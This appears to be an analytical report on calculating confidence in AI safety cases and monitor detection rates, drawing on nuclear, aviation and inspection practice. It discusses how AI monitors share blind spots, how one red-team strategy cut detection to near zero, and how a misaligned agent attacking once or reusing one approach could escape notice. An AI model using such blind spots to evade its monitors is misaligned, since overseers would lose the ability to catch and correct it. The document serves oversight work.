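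The new method doesn't always give higher confidence than the old one. Barrett and colleagues had also considered a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. It depended on detecting every new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), then updating the safety case (81%), then removing the system (56%). Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication is correct here because each step depends on the one before, so the confidence is still only about 22%. Detection is the weakest step, and even if the other two were certain to succeed, confidence in the claim would be only 48%.

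The strongest criticism comes from *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), in which two NASA researchers examined 12 techniques and found that nine could give implausible answers. In one example, an argument had good evidence for each of 21 hazards, and the technique scored the support for its safety claim at 0.80. When the researchers replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly undermined it, the score fell only to 0.77. They then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08.

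In another of their examples, which is especially relevant to unseen failures, a technique calculated about 90% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 99.9% confident that the list of hazards was complete. It still calculated 86% when the assessor was only 0.1% confident that the list was complete.

Graydon and Holloway accept that the underlying probability theory may be sound, but they object that nobody had shown that ordinary safety analysts would get trustworthy answers from these techniques. The main evidence they found was an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 experts. They suggest testing whether different analysts reach similar figures, and whether low confidence predicts accidents. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models act as the experts. This could make the figures easier to reproduce, but as Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique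 that always reports medium confidence would also be perfectly reproducible.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these counterexamples because it requires a logical check of the argument, including a search for defeaters, before anyone calculates a number. The arithmetic alone could still hide a problem. If 21 hazards carry equal weight, with 95% confidence for 20 of them and 5% for the last, the average confidence is about 91%. A reviewer who did the logical check properly would reject the argument before calculating that average.

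Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that avoiding numbers can be dangerous. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. But they acknowledge that numbers can mislead too. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on overconfident risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals.

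Graydon and Holloway have the better case on release decisions. Surviving a set of counterexamples isn't evidence that a method gives accurate answers, and nobody has yet tested these calculations against the later safety record of AI systems. Until someone does, a company shouldn't base a model's release on its safety case scoring above some threshold. It can still use rough figures to find the weakest step in an argument.

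Rough figures are also enough to show when a target can't be met. If a company is 95% confident in its whole argument and can't say how bad things would be if the argument were wrong, the bound *x* + *y* − *xy* can't go below 5%. The target in the hypothetical safety case by Buhl and colleagues is a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. No company could be confident enough in one argument to meet that target, so it would also need separate reasons to think that catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails.

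### Reporting a bound

A reader needs four things to judge a bound: the figure, the confidence attached to it, the assumptions behind it, and any doubt that the calculation leaves out. The invented claim about 300 staged deletions gave only the first two. A fuller version would be:

> Our monitor flagged all 300 separately written deletion cases, so we are 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of cases written this way. We assume it runs in production with its test settings. We think there is a 10% chance that real deletions are too different for this result to apply, in which case we have no upper bound on the miss rate. None of these figures account for an agent that knows how the monitor works.

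If staff treat the 95% as a degree of belief, the two doubts add up to at most 15%. The formula then gives a bound of 0.15 + 0.01 − 0.0015, or about 16%, on the chance of missing the next real deletion. The company might otherwise have reported 1% as its headline figure.

The company can also use the breakdown to decide what evidence to collect next. More staged cases could lower the bound by at most about six points, while the other ten depend on evidence about real deletions. The 10% is a judgement, so the company should explain who made it and why, and show how the bound changes if that figure is 5% or 20%. If nobody can defend a figure for that doubt, the company should limit its claim to the staged cases and describe the doubt in words, because leaving it out of the calculation without saying so would treat it as zero.

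## Can detection chances be combined across safeguards and repeated attempts?

One monitor can rarely support a very low miss rate, so companies add more safeguards. They also expect to get more than one chance to catch a misbehaving agent. Multiplying miss rates across safeguards or attempts gives the right combined rate only if the misses are independent. For example, two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases together miss 1% only if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same case.

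### What multiplication assumes

Some harmful cases are harder to spot than others. Let *m₁(x)* and *m₂(x)* be the chances that each monitor misses a particular case *x*, and let *p₁* and *p₂* be their overall miss rates. If the two verdicts on any single case are independent, averaging over all harmful cases gives:

P(both miss) = average of m₁(x) × m₂(x) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The last term is the covariance of difficulty. It is positive when cases that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other, and zero when a case's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other.

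Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases, and half of each one's misses are cases that neither can detect. The joint miss rate is then at least 5%, or about 5.3% if the remaining misses are independent. Adding the second monitor roughly halves the misses, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would give a tenfold cut, to 1%.

This can happen even if the monitors have no complete blind spot. In the next example, the agent's text reveals the harm in 80% of cases.

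| Monitor | Misses when the text reveals the harm | Misses when it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor A | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| Text monitor B | 2% | 42% | 10% |
| Rule that watches network traffic | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The two text monitors together miss about 3.6% of cases. Monitor A and the network rule together miss only 0.36%, which is lower than if their misses were independent, because each tends to catch the kinds of cases the other misses. All three individually have the same overall miss rate, so a company that knew only those rates couldn't tell which pair to choose.

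These figures assume that staff look at a case if either monitor flags it. If staff see a case only when both monitors flag it, perhaps to cut false alarms, the second monitor lowers the detection rate. Two independent monitors that each catch 90% would then catch 81% together.

Multiplying miss rates also makes it seem that a company needs far less testing. To show directly that a pair of monitors misses at most 0.1% of staged cases, a company needs about 3,000 cases without a joint miss. But 95 cases per monitor, all flagged, would support a miss rate of at most about 3.1% for each, and multiplying those gives roughly 0.1%. This calculation uses more than 2,800 fewer tests because it assumes that the monitors' misses are independent.

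### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the idea in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

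Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later traced the faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while other mistakes had little in common but happened to cause failures on the same inputs.

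Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how this can happen without any contact between the teams. They treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write. If θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input *x*, then for two versions drawn separately:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ)² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative. Unless every input is equally hard, separately written versions will therefore fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

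Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, as it is for text monitor A and the network rule. For the covariance to be negative, the methods have to differ in which cases are hard for them, and using separate teams isn't enough to ensure that.

The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not hold for other software. Voting between versions still failed much less often than a typical single version. Extra safeguards are usually worth having, but Knight and Leveson's result is a good reason not to multiply their miss rates without evidence that they fail independently.

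### Do language models miss the same things?

AI monitors have more in common than those students did. Many language models learn from overlapping text through similar training methods, and some are built directly from others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree when both are wrong, using 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those. Monitors bought from two different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes.

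Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Goel and colleagues reported the same trend across 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), after correcting for the agreement any two accurate models would have by chance. They also found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, which would be a problem in a monitor. A company that upgrades both of its monitors may lower each one's miss rate while making their remaining misses overlap more.

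For monitors, how often every model is wrong at once is a better measure than how often models agree on a wrong answer. A model can get an exam question wrong in several ways, but a monitor has only one way to miss a harmful transcript. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. If the errors had been independent and each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003% of questions.

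*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect about three such questions, even if each model had been wrong on 80% of the questions. Some of the 160 may have had faulty answer keys that marked correct answers as wrong.

A majority vote of the 15 models on Colombian law scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because so many models made the same mistakes. Monitors can do better than a majority vote if a company sends a case to a person whenever any monitor flags it, and that person resolves the disagreement. This produces more false alarms. Anthropic's two offline monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April 2026, so together they could flag up to 2.2% of the traffic that both read.

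Exam questions are also very different from an agent's transcripts, and there is little public evidence on whether real monitors miss the same cases. In April, Anthropic built both offline monitors, and a third that reviews proposed code changes, on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the two offline monitors ran on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which is at best a small increase in variety.

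Anthropic's April tests allow one direct comparison, between the older and newer versions of the monitor that reads prompts. The newer version withstood more of the red team's medium-effort strategies, but the best strategy reduced both versions' detection rates to roughly zero, so running them together would not have helped against it.

### One cause, several safeguards

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, two safeguards that judge cases in entirely different ways can still fail together if someone switches them both off.

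On Anthropic's contractor platform, one setting turned off both the biology classifiers and the record of their flags. These were meant to be two layers of protection, one to block a harmful exchange and one to let staff find it afterwards. If each layer had an independent 2% chance of being off on a given platform, both would be off on one platform in 2,500. If one setting controlled both and had the same 2% chance of being off, both would be off on one platform in 50.

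Other safeguards were weak in the same place. The Next Web reported that many of the vendors who vetted the contractors had no screening that could stop the attackers Anthropic was concerned about. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. That conclusion is right, because a common cause usually affects more safeguards than the two where someone noticed it.

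In the four cybersecurity incidents, it would similarly have been badly wrong to count the sealed environment, the safeguards and the model's own restraint as three independent layers. Running the models without the usual cyber safeguards was reasonable only if the test environment was sealed, and an accidental internet connection removed that barrier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The connection made those instructions false, so a model that believed them had less reason to hold back.

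Arguments can also share a cause of failure. Anthropic's April risk estimate has two parts, the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. Both draw on the same tests of covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing anything down. If those tests are wrong, the model may have hidden its intentions from the alignment assessment and may also be able to hide its actions from the monitors.

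Here is what that can do to the numbers, all of them invented. A company puts the chance of an attempt at 5% and the chance that an attempt would go undetected at 10%, and multiplies to get 0.5%. But those figures are averages over two possibilities:

| | Chance of this | Attempt | Undetected, if attempted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert capability tests are right | 95% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 0.23% |
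| Covert capability tests are wrong | 5% | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each row gives 1.4%, nearly three times the product. Most of that risk comes from the unlikely row in which both of the company's estimates are far too low.

The August report depends at least as much on the claim that models lack covert capabilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post about the report, calls this claim the most important one, because several later claims rely on treating a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that the models are not misaligned. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

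### Many attempts, one blind spot

The formula for finding harmful transcripts in a random sample also works for repeated attempts. If a monitor has a chance *d* of catching each one, and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts:

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

With a *d* of 50%, five attempts give 97% and ten give 99.9%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor cannot detect the agent's approach at all. The formula then applies only in the other 90% of cases, so the chance of detection is 87% after five attempts and 89.9% after ten, and it can never exceed 90%. After a few attempts, nearly all the remaining chance of escaping detection comes from the 10% of cases the monitor cannot detect, so raising *d* hardly helps.

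The chance of catching an agent over repeated attempts depends heavily on whether it varies its approach. Take the red team with ten strategies, whose monitor flagged 99% of attempts using nine of them and none using the tenth. An agent that picks one strategy at random and sticks to it has a 10% chance of never being caught. If it picks at random each time, its chance of evading detection on two attempts is only about 1.2%. Copies of one model given similar tasks will often behave alike, so a company shouldn't assume that each attempt will use a freshly chosen strategy.

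Anthropic makes a related argument about plans that spread between copies of a model. It argues that if a large piece of information relevant to misalignment reached hundreds of copies within a few days, a staff member would probably come across it. If 300 exposures each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, there would be a 95% chance that someone would notice. This calculation fails if all 300 pass through one channel that nobody reads. Anthropic acknowledges that models might find unmonitored channels or write text that people can't interpret, but considers the remaining risk low for Mythos Preview.

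### Will there be a second attempt?

None of this helps if the agent attacks only once. Anthropic's April report argued that a model willing to attack once would probably do so several times, unless the first attack changes the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones. A footnote supports this with a calculation.

Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with probability *p*, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. Even then it is only (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 37% as *n* grows, so the chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice approaches 63%. The footnote's printed formula is missing a leading "1 −", but its figures are correct.

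The 63% includes a chance of about 37% that the model never attacks and a chance of only 26% that it attacks two or more times. But the claim in the text is about a model that has attacked at least once. For such a model, the chance of a second attack is 26/(100 − 37), or about 42%, so at the footnote's attack rate, a model that attacks at all is more likely than not to attack exactly once.

The table extends the calculation to other attack rates, assuming many opportunities. The last column uses a 57% chance that each attack reaches a reviewer. This estimate comes from Anthropic's seven real transcripts and its small filter test, and it does not account for unread traffic.

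| Expected number of attacks | Never or at least twice | At least twice, given at least one | At least one caught, given at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% | 69% |
| 1.26 | 64% | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% | 86% |

If λ is the expected number of attacks, two or more attacks become more likely than exactly one when e^λ > 1 + 2λ, or when λ is above about 1.26. Anthropic adds that "never or at least twice" is even more probable in practice, because a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate perfectly. That's true, but if the rate is too low, the increase comes entirely from "never". At 0.1 expected attacks, repetition raises the monitor's chance of detection by about one percentage point over its chance against a single attack.

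Anthropic has a better argument available. Nobody knows a model's attack rate to within a factor of ten, and only a narrow range of rates makes exactly one attack likely. Suppose staff think the expected number of attacks is between 0.001 and 1,000, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Under that assumption, a model that attacks once has about an 87% chance of attacking again, because the first attack is evidence that the rate is high.

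However, this repair depends on giving real weight to high attack rates. If staff are confident that the expected number of attempts is at most one, the same calculation gives only 21%. Anthropic argues in the rest of its case that its models are very unlikely to attempt serious harm, and the more that argument lowers the plausible attack rate, the less the company can count on a second attempt. The two arguments are compatible only if the remaining doubt is mostly about a model that would attack often.

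Repetition is still the first of the August report's four steps against reversible threats. That step depends on how likely further attempts are once one has occurred, which the April footnote doesn't establish and the later steps don't supply. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarizes it, the second step also requires "many" of the attempts to occur where a monitor reads them.

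A stronger version of the argument would start by specifying the kind of misalignment. If a feature of a prompt triggers harmful behaviour 5% of the time, and agents encounter that feature 1,000 times a month, they would make about 50 harmful attempts a month. Anthropic could estimate such rates from milder misbehaviour it has already recorded. But all 50 attempts would share the same trigger, and often the same tool and setting, so a single gap in monitoring could hide them all.

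### When multiplication is legitimate

A company can multiply two monitors' miss rates if it has evidence that how hard a case is for one monitor is unrelated to how hard it is for the other. The best way to get this evidence is to run both monitors on the same harmful cases, sort the cases into groups of similar difficulty, multiply the miss rates within each group, and then average the results across groups. Multiplying two headline rates ignores the covariance between the monitors' miss rates because each rate has already been averaged over all cases.

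It is often simpler to treat the pair as one system and count the cases that both missed. This needs no assumption about independence, although the result still applies only to cases like those in the test. For two monitors that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate a company can claim depends on what it knows:

| What the company knows about the overlap | Joint miss rate it can claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 10% |
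| Half of each monitor's misses are cases neither can see, and the rest are independent | About 5.3% |
| Both monitors missed four of the same 300 staged cases | At most about 3%, with 95% confidence |
| Their misses are unrelated across all kinds of case | 1% |

The 10% in the first row is the worst case because two monitors can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. A company with no evidence about how much the monitors' misses overlap should claim that figure, without counting any benefit from the second monitor.

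Tests on transcripts won't reveal a switch that several safeguards share, so the company also has to list what the safeguards have in common, such as settings, logs, underlying models and the staff who review flags. It can then remove each of these in a test copy of the system and see which safeguards stop working. The company would have found the contractor problem within days if it had planted a harmless test case on every platform and checked that each safeguard responded.

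For repeated attempts, *d* should be the end-to-end detection rate, and the company should multiply the chance of detecting at least one attempt by the chance that the monitor can detect the approach at all. With a *d* of 57%, three attempts and a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect the approach, the overall chance of detection is about 83%. The company also needs evidence that three attempts would happen, and that staff could still undo the damage from any attempts before the first detection.

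## How do nuclear power, aviation and other industries limit such claims?

Engineers in several industries have relied for decades on safeguards that they know are imperfect. Inspectors miss some cracks in metal parts, and self-tests miss some faults in electronics. Regulators still accept these safeguards, but they restrict what engineers can claim for them. The wording varies by field:

| Field | What the safeguard detects | How engineers word the claim |
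|---|---|---|
| Crack inspection | Cracks in metal parts | "We find 90% of cracks of this size, with 95% confidence" |
| Electronic safety systems | Faults in their own hardware | "Self-tests detect 90% of dangerous failures" |
| Satellite navigation | Errors in satellite signals | "On any approach, the chance that the error exceeds our stated bound is below one in ten million" |
| Reactor protection | Conditions that could damage the reactor | "The system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands" |
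| Aircraft software | Nothing, because the claim is about how engineers built the software | "We developed this software to Level A" |

### Cracks in metal

Inspectors look for cracks in critical aircraft and spacecraft parts with fluorescent dye, ultrasound, X-rays or electric currents. A large crack is usually easier to find than a small one, so a single detection rate for all cracks would mean little. Engineers instead measure how the probability of detection (POD) changes with crack size. If inspectors record only whether they found each crack, engineers often fit a curve of this form, where *a* is the size:

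POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁a))

Suppose a test gives *b₀* = −4.4 and *b₁* = 2.2 per millimetre. Inspectors then find about 10% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 2 mm cracks and 90% of 3 mm cracks. Because the 3 mm figure is an estimate, engineers quote a larger size, called a90/95, which might be 3.6 mm. In 95% of similar tests, the method used to calculate a90/95 would give a size larger than the one at which inspectors actually find 90% of cracks.

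The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A, explains how to run such a test. The test is meant to determine the largest crack an inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can find. The handbook is guidance that contractors don't have to follow. It calls for at least 60 cracked sites if inspectors record only hits and misses, and at least three times as many uncracked ones to measure false alarms. Testing only the best inspector is unacceptable. The cracks should resemble those that form in service, because otherwise the test may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy".

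Cracks that every inspector finds add little information, and the handbook describes an ultrasonic test that engineers design to miss about a third of its targets. Companies that test AI monitors tend to use tests that the monitors rarely fail. In April 2026, Anthropic's monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts, so the result could not show how subtle a case has to be before the monitor misses it.

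NASA uses the 90% and 95% figures for parts whose fracture could cause a disaster. The current rules are in *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (NASA, 2023), the third revision of NASA-STD-5009. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to meet the requirement. Each inspector can pass an individual test, commonly by finding 29 cracks out of 29. Or designers can use a table of larger crack sizes that most trained inspectors should find, in which case the inspectors don't need individual tests.

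In 2022 a NASA team traced the sizes in that table to their sources. Some went back to a 1973 study by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International, in which five to seven inspectors per method looked for 420 cracks in aluminium specimens. Chemical etching had made many of the cracks visible to the naked eye, and there were no uncracked specimens. The analysis also pooled cracks of very different sizes, so success with deep cracks counted as evidence about shallow ones. For one inspector, the group used to derive the claimed detectable size included cracks from 0.4 to 4.5 mm deep.

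Engineers believed that 95% of inspectors would meet the 90% and 95% requirement at the sizes in the table. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, reanalysed the 1973 data with modern methods and estimated the actual share:

| Method | Cracks twice as long as deep | Cracks ten times as long as deep |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent dye | 95% | 51% |
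| Ultrasound | 42% | 45% |
| Electric currents | 85% | 17% |
| X-rays | 50% | 50% |

The figures for electric currents come from only four inspectors, and equipment has improved since 1973. But most of the sizes in the table did not come from any detection study. Parker and colleagues concluded that they were based on engineering judgement and computer simulation.

NASA nevertheless used the detectable flaw sizes for half a century without a known failure attributable to them. One likely reason is that spacecraft designers don't rely on inspection to find every crack. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) explains that they have to assume inspectors missed a crack, then show that the part would survive several lifetimes of use with that crack. An error in the detectable size reduces this margin but doesn't lead directly to a broken part.

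### Faults in electronics

A controller that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency may do nothing for years. A fault in it could go unnoticed until the day the plant needs it, so such controllers test themselves. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, rates these self-tests by their diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures detected / rate of all dangerous failures

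The standard treats 60% as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. Engineers calculate coverage by listing the ways each component could fail dangerously, estimating how often each failure would happen, and working out which self-test would detect it. They don't plant faults and count how many the self-tests catch. The standard also limits the coverage they can claim for each type of self-test. They can claim only low coverage for a parity bit, which detects one wrong bit in a stored number but not two, but they can claim high coverage for keeping two copies of the memory and comparing them.

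In this invented example, rates are in failures per billion hours:

| Dangerous failure | Rate | Coverage credited | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal sticks at one value | 600 | 99% | 6 |
| Sensor signal drifts slowly | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| Processor stops | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 86.4% | 136 |

The controller has low coverage overall, although two of its three self-tests are good. If the engineers had forgotten slow drift, they would have calculated 97.7% and claimed medium coverage. The AI company that leaves subtle sabotage out of its tests makes the same mistake, but an assessor could find the engineers' omission more easily because they list the failures before they calculate the percentage.

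Under the usual route in IEC 61508, a complex device with no backup channel can't claim even the second-lowest of four safety levels unless at least 90% of its failures are either harmless or detected. For systems that have to act often or continuously, the standard generally counts a self-test only if it finds the fault and the system responds before an accident can develop. Under a similar rule, an offline AI monitor that flags an irreversible deletion the next morning would get no credit.

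The most important limit is that diagnostic coverage applies only to random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. A software design mistake is present in every copy, and tables of component failure rates don't include it. The standard requires particular methods of development and testing for those mistakes. An AI monitor's blind spot is much more like a design mistake than a worn component, so a company that applied the 60%, 90% and 99% bands to its monitors would be using them for something they were not designed to measure.

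### Errors in satellite signals

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which lets pilots use GPS to descend towards a runway in poor visibility. Ground stations check the satellite signals and send aircraft corrections, along with data that each receiver uses to calculate a bound on its own position error. If the bound is too large for an approach, the pilot can't use WAAS for that approach. The system is dangerous when the true error is larger than the bound, because the pilot then trusts a position that is wrong. Engineers call this hazardously misleading information.

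WAAS nearly failed because it was difficult to prove that this would be rare enough. According to Nextgov's *Algorithm experts give WAAS advice* (2000), the FAA and its contractor Raytheon stopped work on the nearly $3 billion system early that year, after its monitor failed to detect an instance of hazardously misleading information in testing. US government auditors found that the team in charge had not worked out with Raytheon how to prove that the system met the safety requirement, Aviation Today (2002) reported. The FAA then brought in a panel of experts, who changed several parts of the design in their first two years.

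Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, describe what the panel learned. The requirement is that the true error exceeds the bound in fewer than one in ten million approaches. This has to include every cause, so engineers divide the allowance between the possible faults. The miss rate they can accept for one fault then depends on how often it happens:

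allowed miss rate = share of the allowance / chance of the fault

Suppose they give one satellite fault a tenth of the allowance, or one in 100 million approaches. If the fault affects one approach in 100,000, the monitor may miss at most one in 1,000 of those faults. If the fault turns out to be ten times as common, the monitor may miss at most one in 10,000.

For each kind of fault, the engineers write a threat model that describes what goes wrong, how large the error can be and how likely it is. The threats to WAAS include satellite clock errors, distorted signals, disturbances in the upper atmosphere and faults in WAAS itself. Walter and colleagues call these models the most important lesson and the part that the original design most lacked. They accept that no system can protect against every conceivable threat, so engineers may leave out a threat if they can show that it is impossible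 or extremely improbable. Intuition is a poor guide to which threats are improbable enough, because a fault that happens once a century still has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any given hour, which is ten times the whole allowance for an approach.

The monitor can't detect small errors, so the bound also has to cover the largest error that could go undetected. WAAS bounds are about three times as large as they would need to be in a system without faults. As with cracks, engineers work out what they could have missed and make sure the user is safe anyway.

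#### No averaging over good and bad conditions

The one-in-ten-million limit applies to each approach separately. Engineers can't offset the extra risk at an airport with poor satellite coverage with the low risk at an airport hundreds of miles away, or average a dangerous hour with a safe afternoon. They have to imagine many aircraft in the same conditions and show that the limit holds for that group.

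Aviation engineers can average risk over a dangerous condition only if it is rare, random, and impossible to predict or observe. For example, storms in the upper atmosphere are certain to happen from time to time, and WAAS, the system that corrects GPS for aircraft, can detect them, so it has to meet its risk limit even during a storm. But nobody can predict exactly when a storm will begin, so engineers can factor in the low probability of a storm for the short time before WAAS detects it.

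An average can hide a serious problem. Walter and colleagues give the example of a receiver that uses eight satellites, one of which has a signal error of 25 metres. With all eight, the error in the aircraft's height is only about 4 metres, well within the bound of 33 metres. If the receiver loses one satellite low on the horizon, it relies much more on the faulty one, and the height error rises to 50 metres, which exceeds the new bound of about 49. Someone who tested only the usual combination of satellites would have missed the fault.

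Pullen, Walter and Enge argue in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that cars, trains and ships don't need such a conservative rule, and that relaxing it would give them smaller error bounds and let them use the system more of the time. An AI company could reasonably apply a less conservative rule to an agent that drafts documents than to one that can change the company's security settings.

### Reactor protection at Sizewell B

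A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they become dangerous. Sizewell B, which began operating in England in 1995, was the first British reactor to depend on computers for this. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the design had a primary system that used software and was supposed to protect against all faults, and a second system, without computers, that protected against the more likely ones. In the same record, a minister said the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the station's owner had made an acceptable safety case for it.

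The licensing discussions that Bishop and colleagues later examined concerned failure rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 demands for the primary system. Daly and Orme (1992) assessed both protection systems in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*. They found that the rates assessors assigned to common-mode (or common-cause) failures, rather than random component failures, limited the reliability that the owner could claim. Adding more copies of the same equipment would therefore have done little to raise that limit.

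A well-run reactor has too few real emergencies to measure the device's failure rate, so engineers simulate them. EDF Energy (2024), which now runs Sizewell B, sets out the requirements for such statistical tests. Staff must generate the tests at random from a model of the conditions the device will meet in use. No test may affect the result of another, and staff need a reliable way to tell whether the device responded correctly. If the tests meet these requirements, the results give an upper bound on the chance of failure per demand.

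Testing quickly becomes impractical as the claimed failure rate falls. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If each simulated emergency lasts ten minutes, that is about seven months of continuous testing. A claim of one failure in 100,000 would take nearly six years.

This is one reason regulators rarely credit a single software-based system with fewer than about one failure in 10,000 demands, however well its engineers built it. Research for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. The limit is a convention rather than a measured property of software. Some programs are surely more reliable than that, but nobody has a convincing way to show which ones.

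An owner who needs more protection has to add a different kind of system and justify the combined figure. When ONR assessed a newer design, the UK EPR, it required the companies to justify the reliability figures for the protection systems both individually and in combination. For another design, ONR accepted that a hardware-based secondary system was different enough from the main one. UK inspectors also expect a stronger justification when a safety case adds up many small claims for low-grade computer systems and the combined claim is better than about one failure in ten demands.

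### Aircraft software without a failure rate

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed why no test could establish such a rate for software. The aviation industry's response was to stop asking for a software failure rate. Its main standard, DO-178C, sets a level of rigour according to how bad the consequences of a software failure could be:

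| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The objectives mostly cover how the developers specify, review and test the software. At Level A, for example, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program releases the brakes only when the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has pressed a switch, the tests must show that either condition alone can prevent the release. The higher levels also require someone other than the developer to check more of the work.

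"Coverage" in DO-178C means the share of the program's code and decisions that the tests exercised. A program can reach 100% and still do the wrong thing, because the tests check it against its written requirements, which may be wrong.

The advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to claim a figure of one in a billion when they can't measure it and no evidence could support it. The disadvantage is that a reader can't tell how much safer Level A software is than Level B software. Airlines have flown enough hours with such software to give reasonable confidence in the levels, but the objectives themselves don't provide that confidence.

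An AI company could adopt similar levels for its monitors. For agents that could do severe damage, it might require an independent red team, separately written test cases and a full retest after every change. This would be better than inventing a miss rate. But a monitor that met every requirement could still miss most real sabotage, and AI monitors have no long safety record to suggest otherwise.

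### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government. His 2009 review concluded that the fire most likely began when leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe. The danger had existed in the design for decades, and Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified it and prevented the accident. Instead, the people who wrote the case widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.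 BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards on its list open and, Haddon-Cave found, did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as complete.

The Nimrod safety case had many of the features that reviewers look for, including a list of hazards and an outside adviser. Its central problem was circular reasoning. The people who prepared it used their belief that the aircraft was safe to decide how hard to look for dangers, then presented the result as evidence that it was safe.

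A safety case that relies on monitors can easily become circular in the same way. A company might argue that its model is trustworthy because months of monitoring have found nothing serious, and that the monitoring is adequate because a trustworthy model wouldn't try to evade it. Each claim depends on the other, and neither has independent support. Anthropic's argument is better because it also uses tests of what its models can hide.

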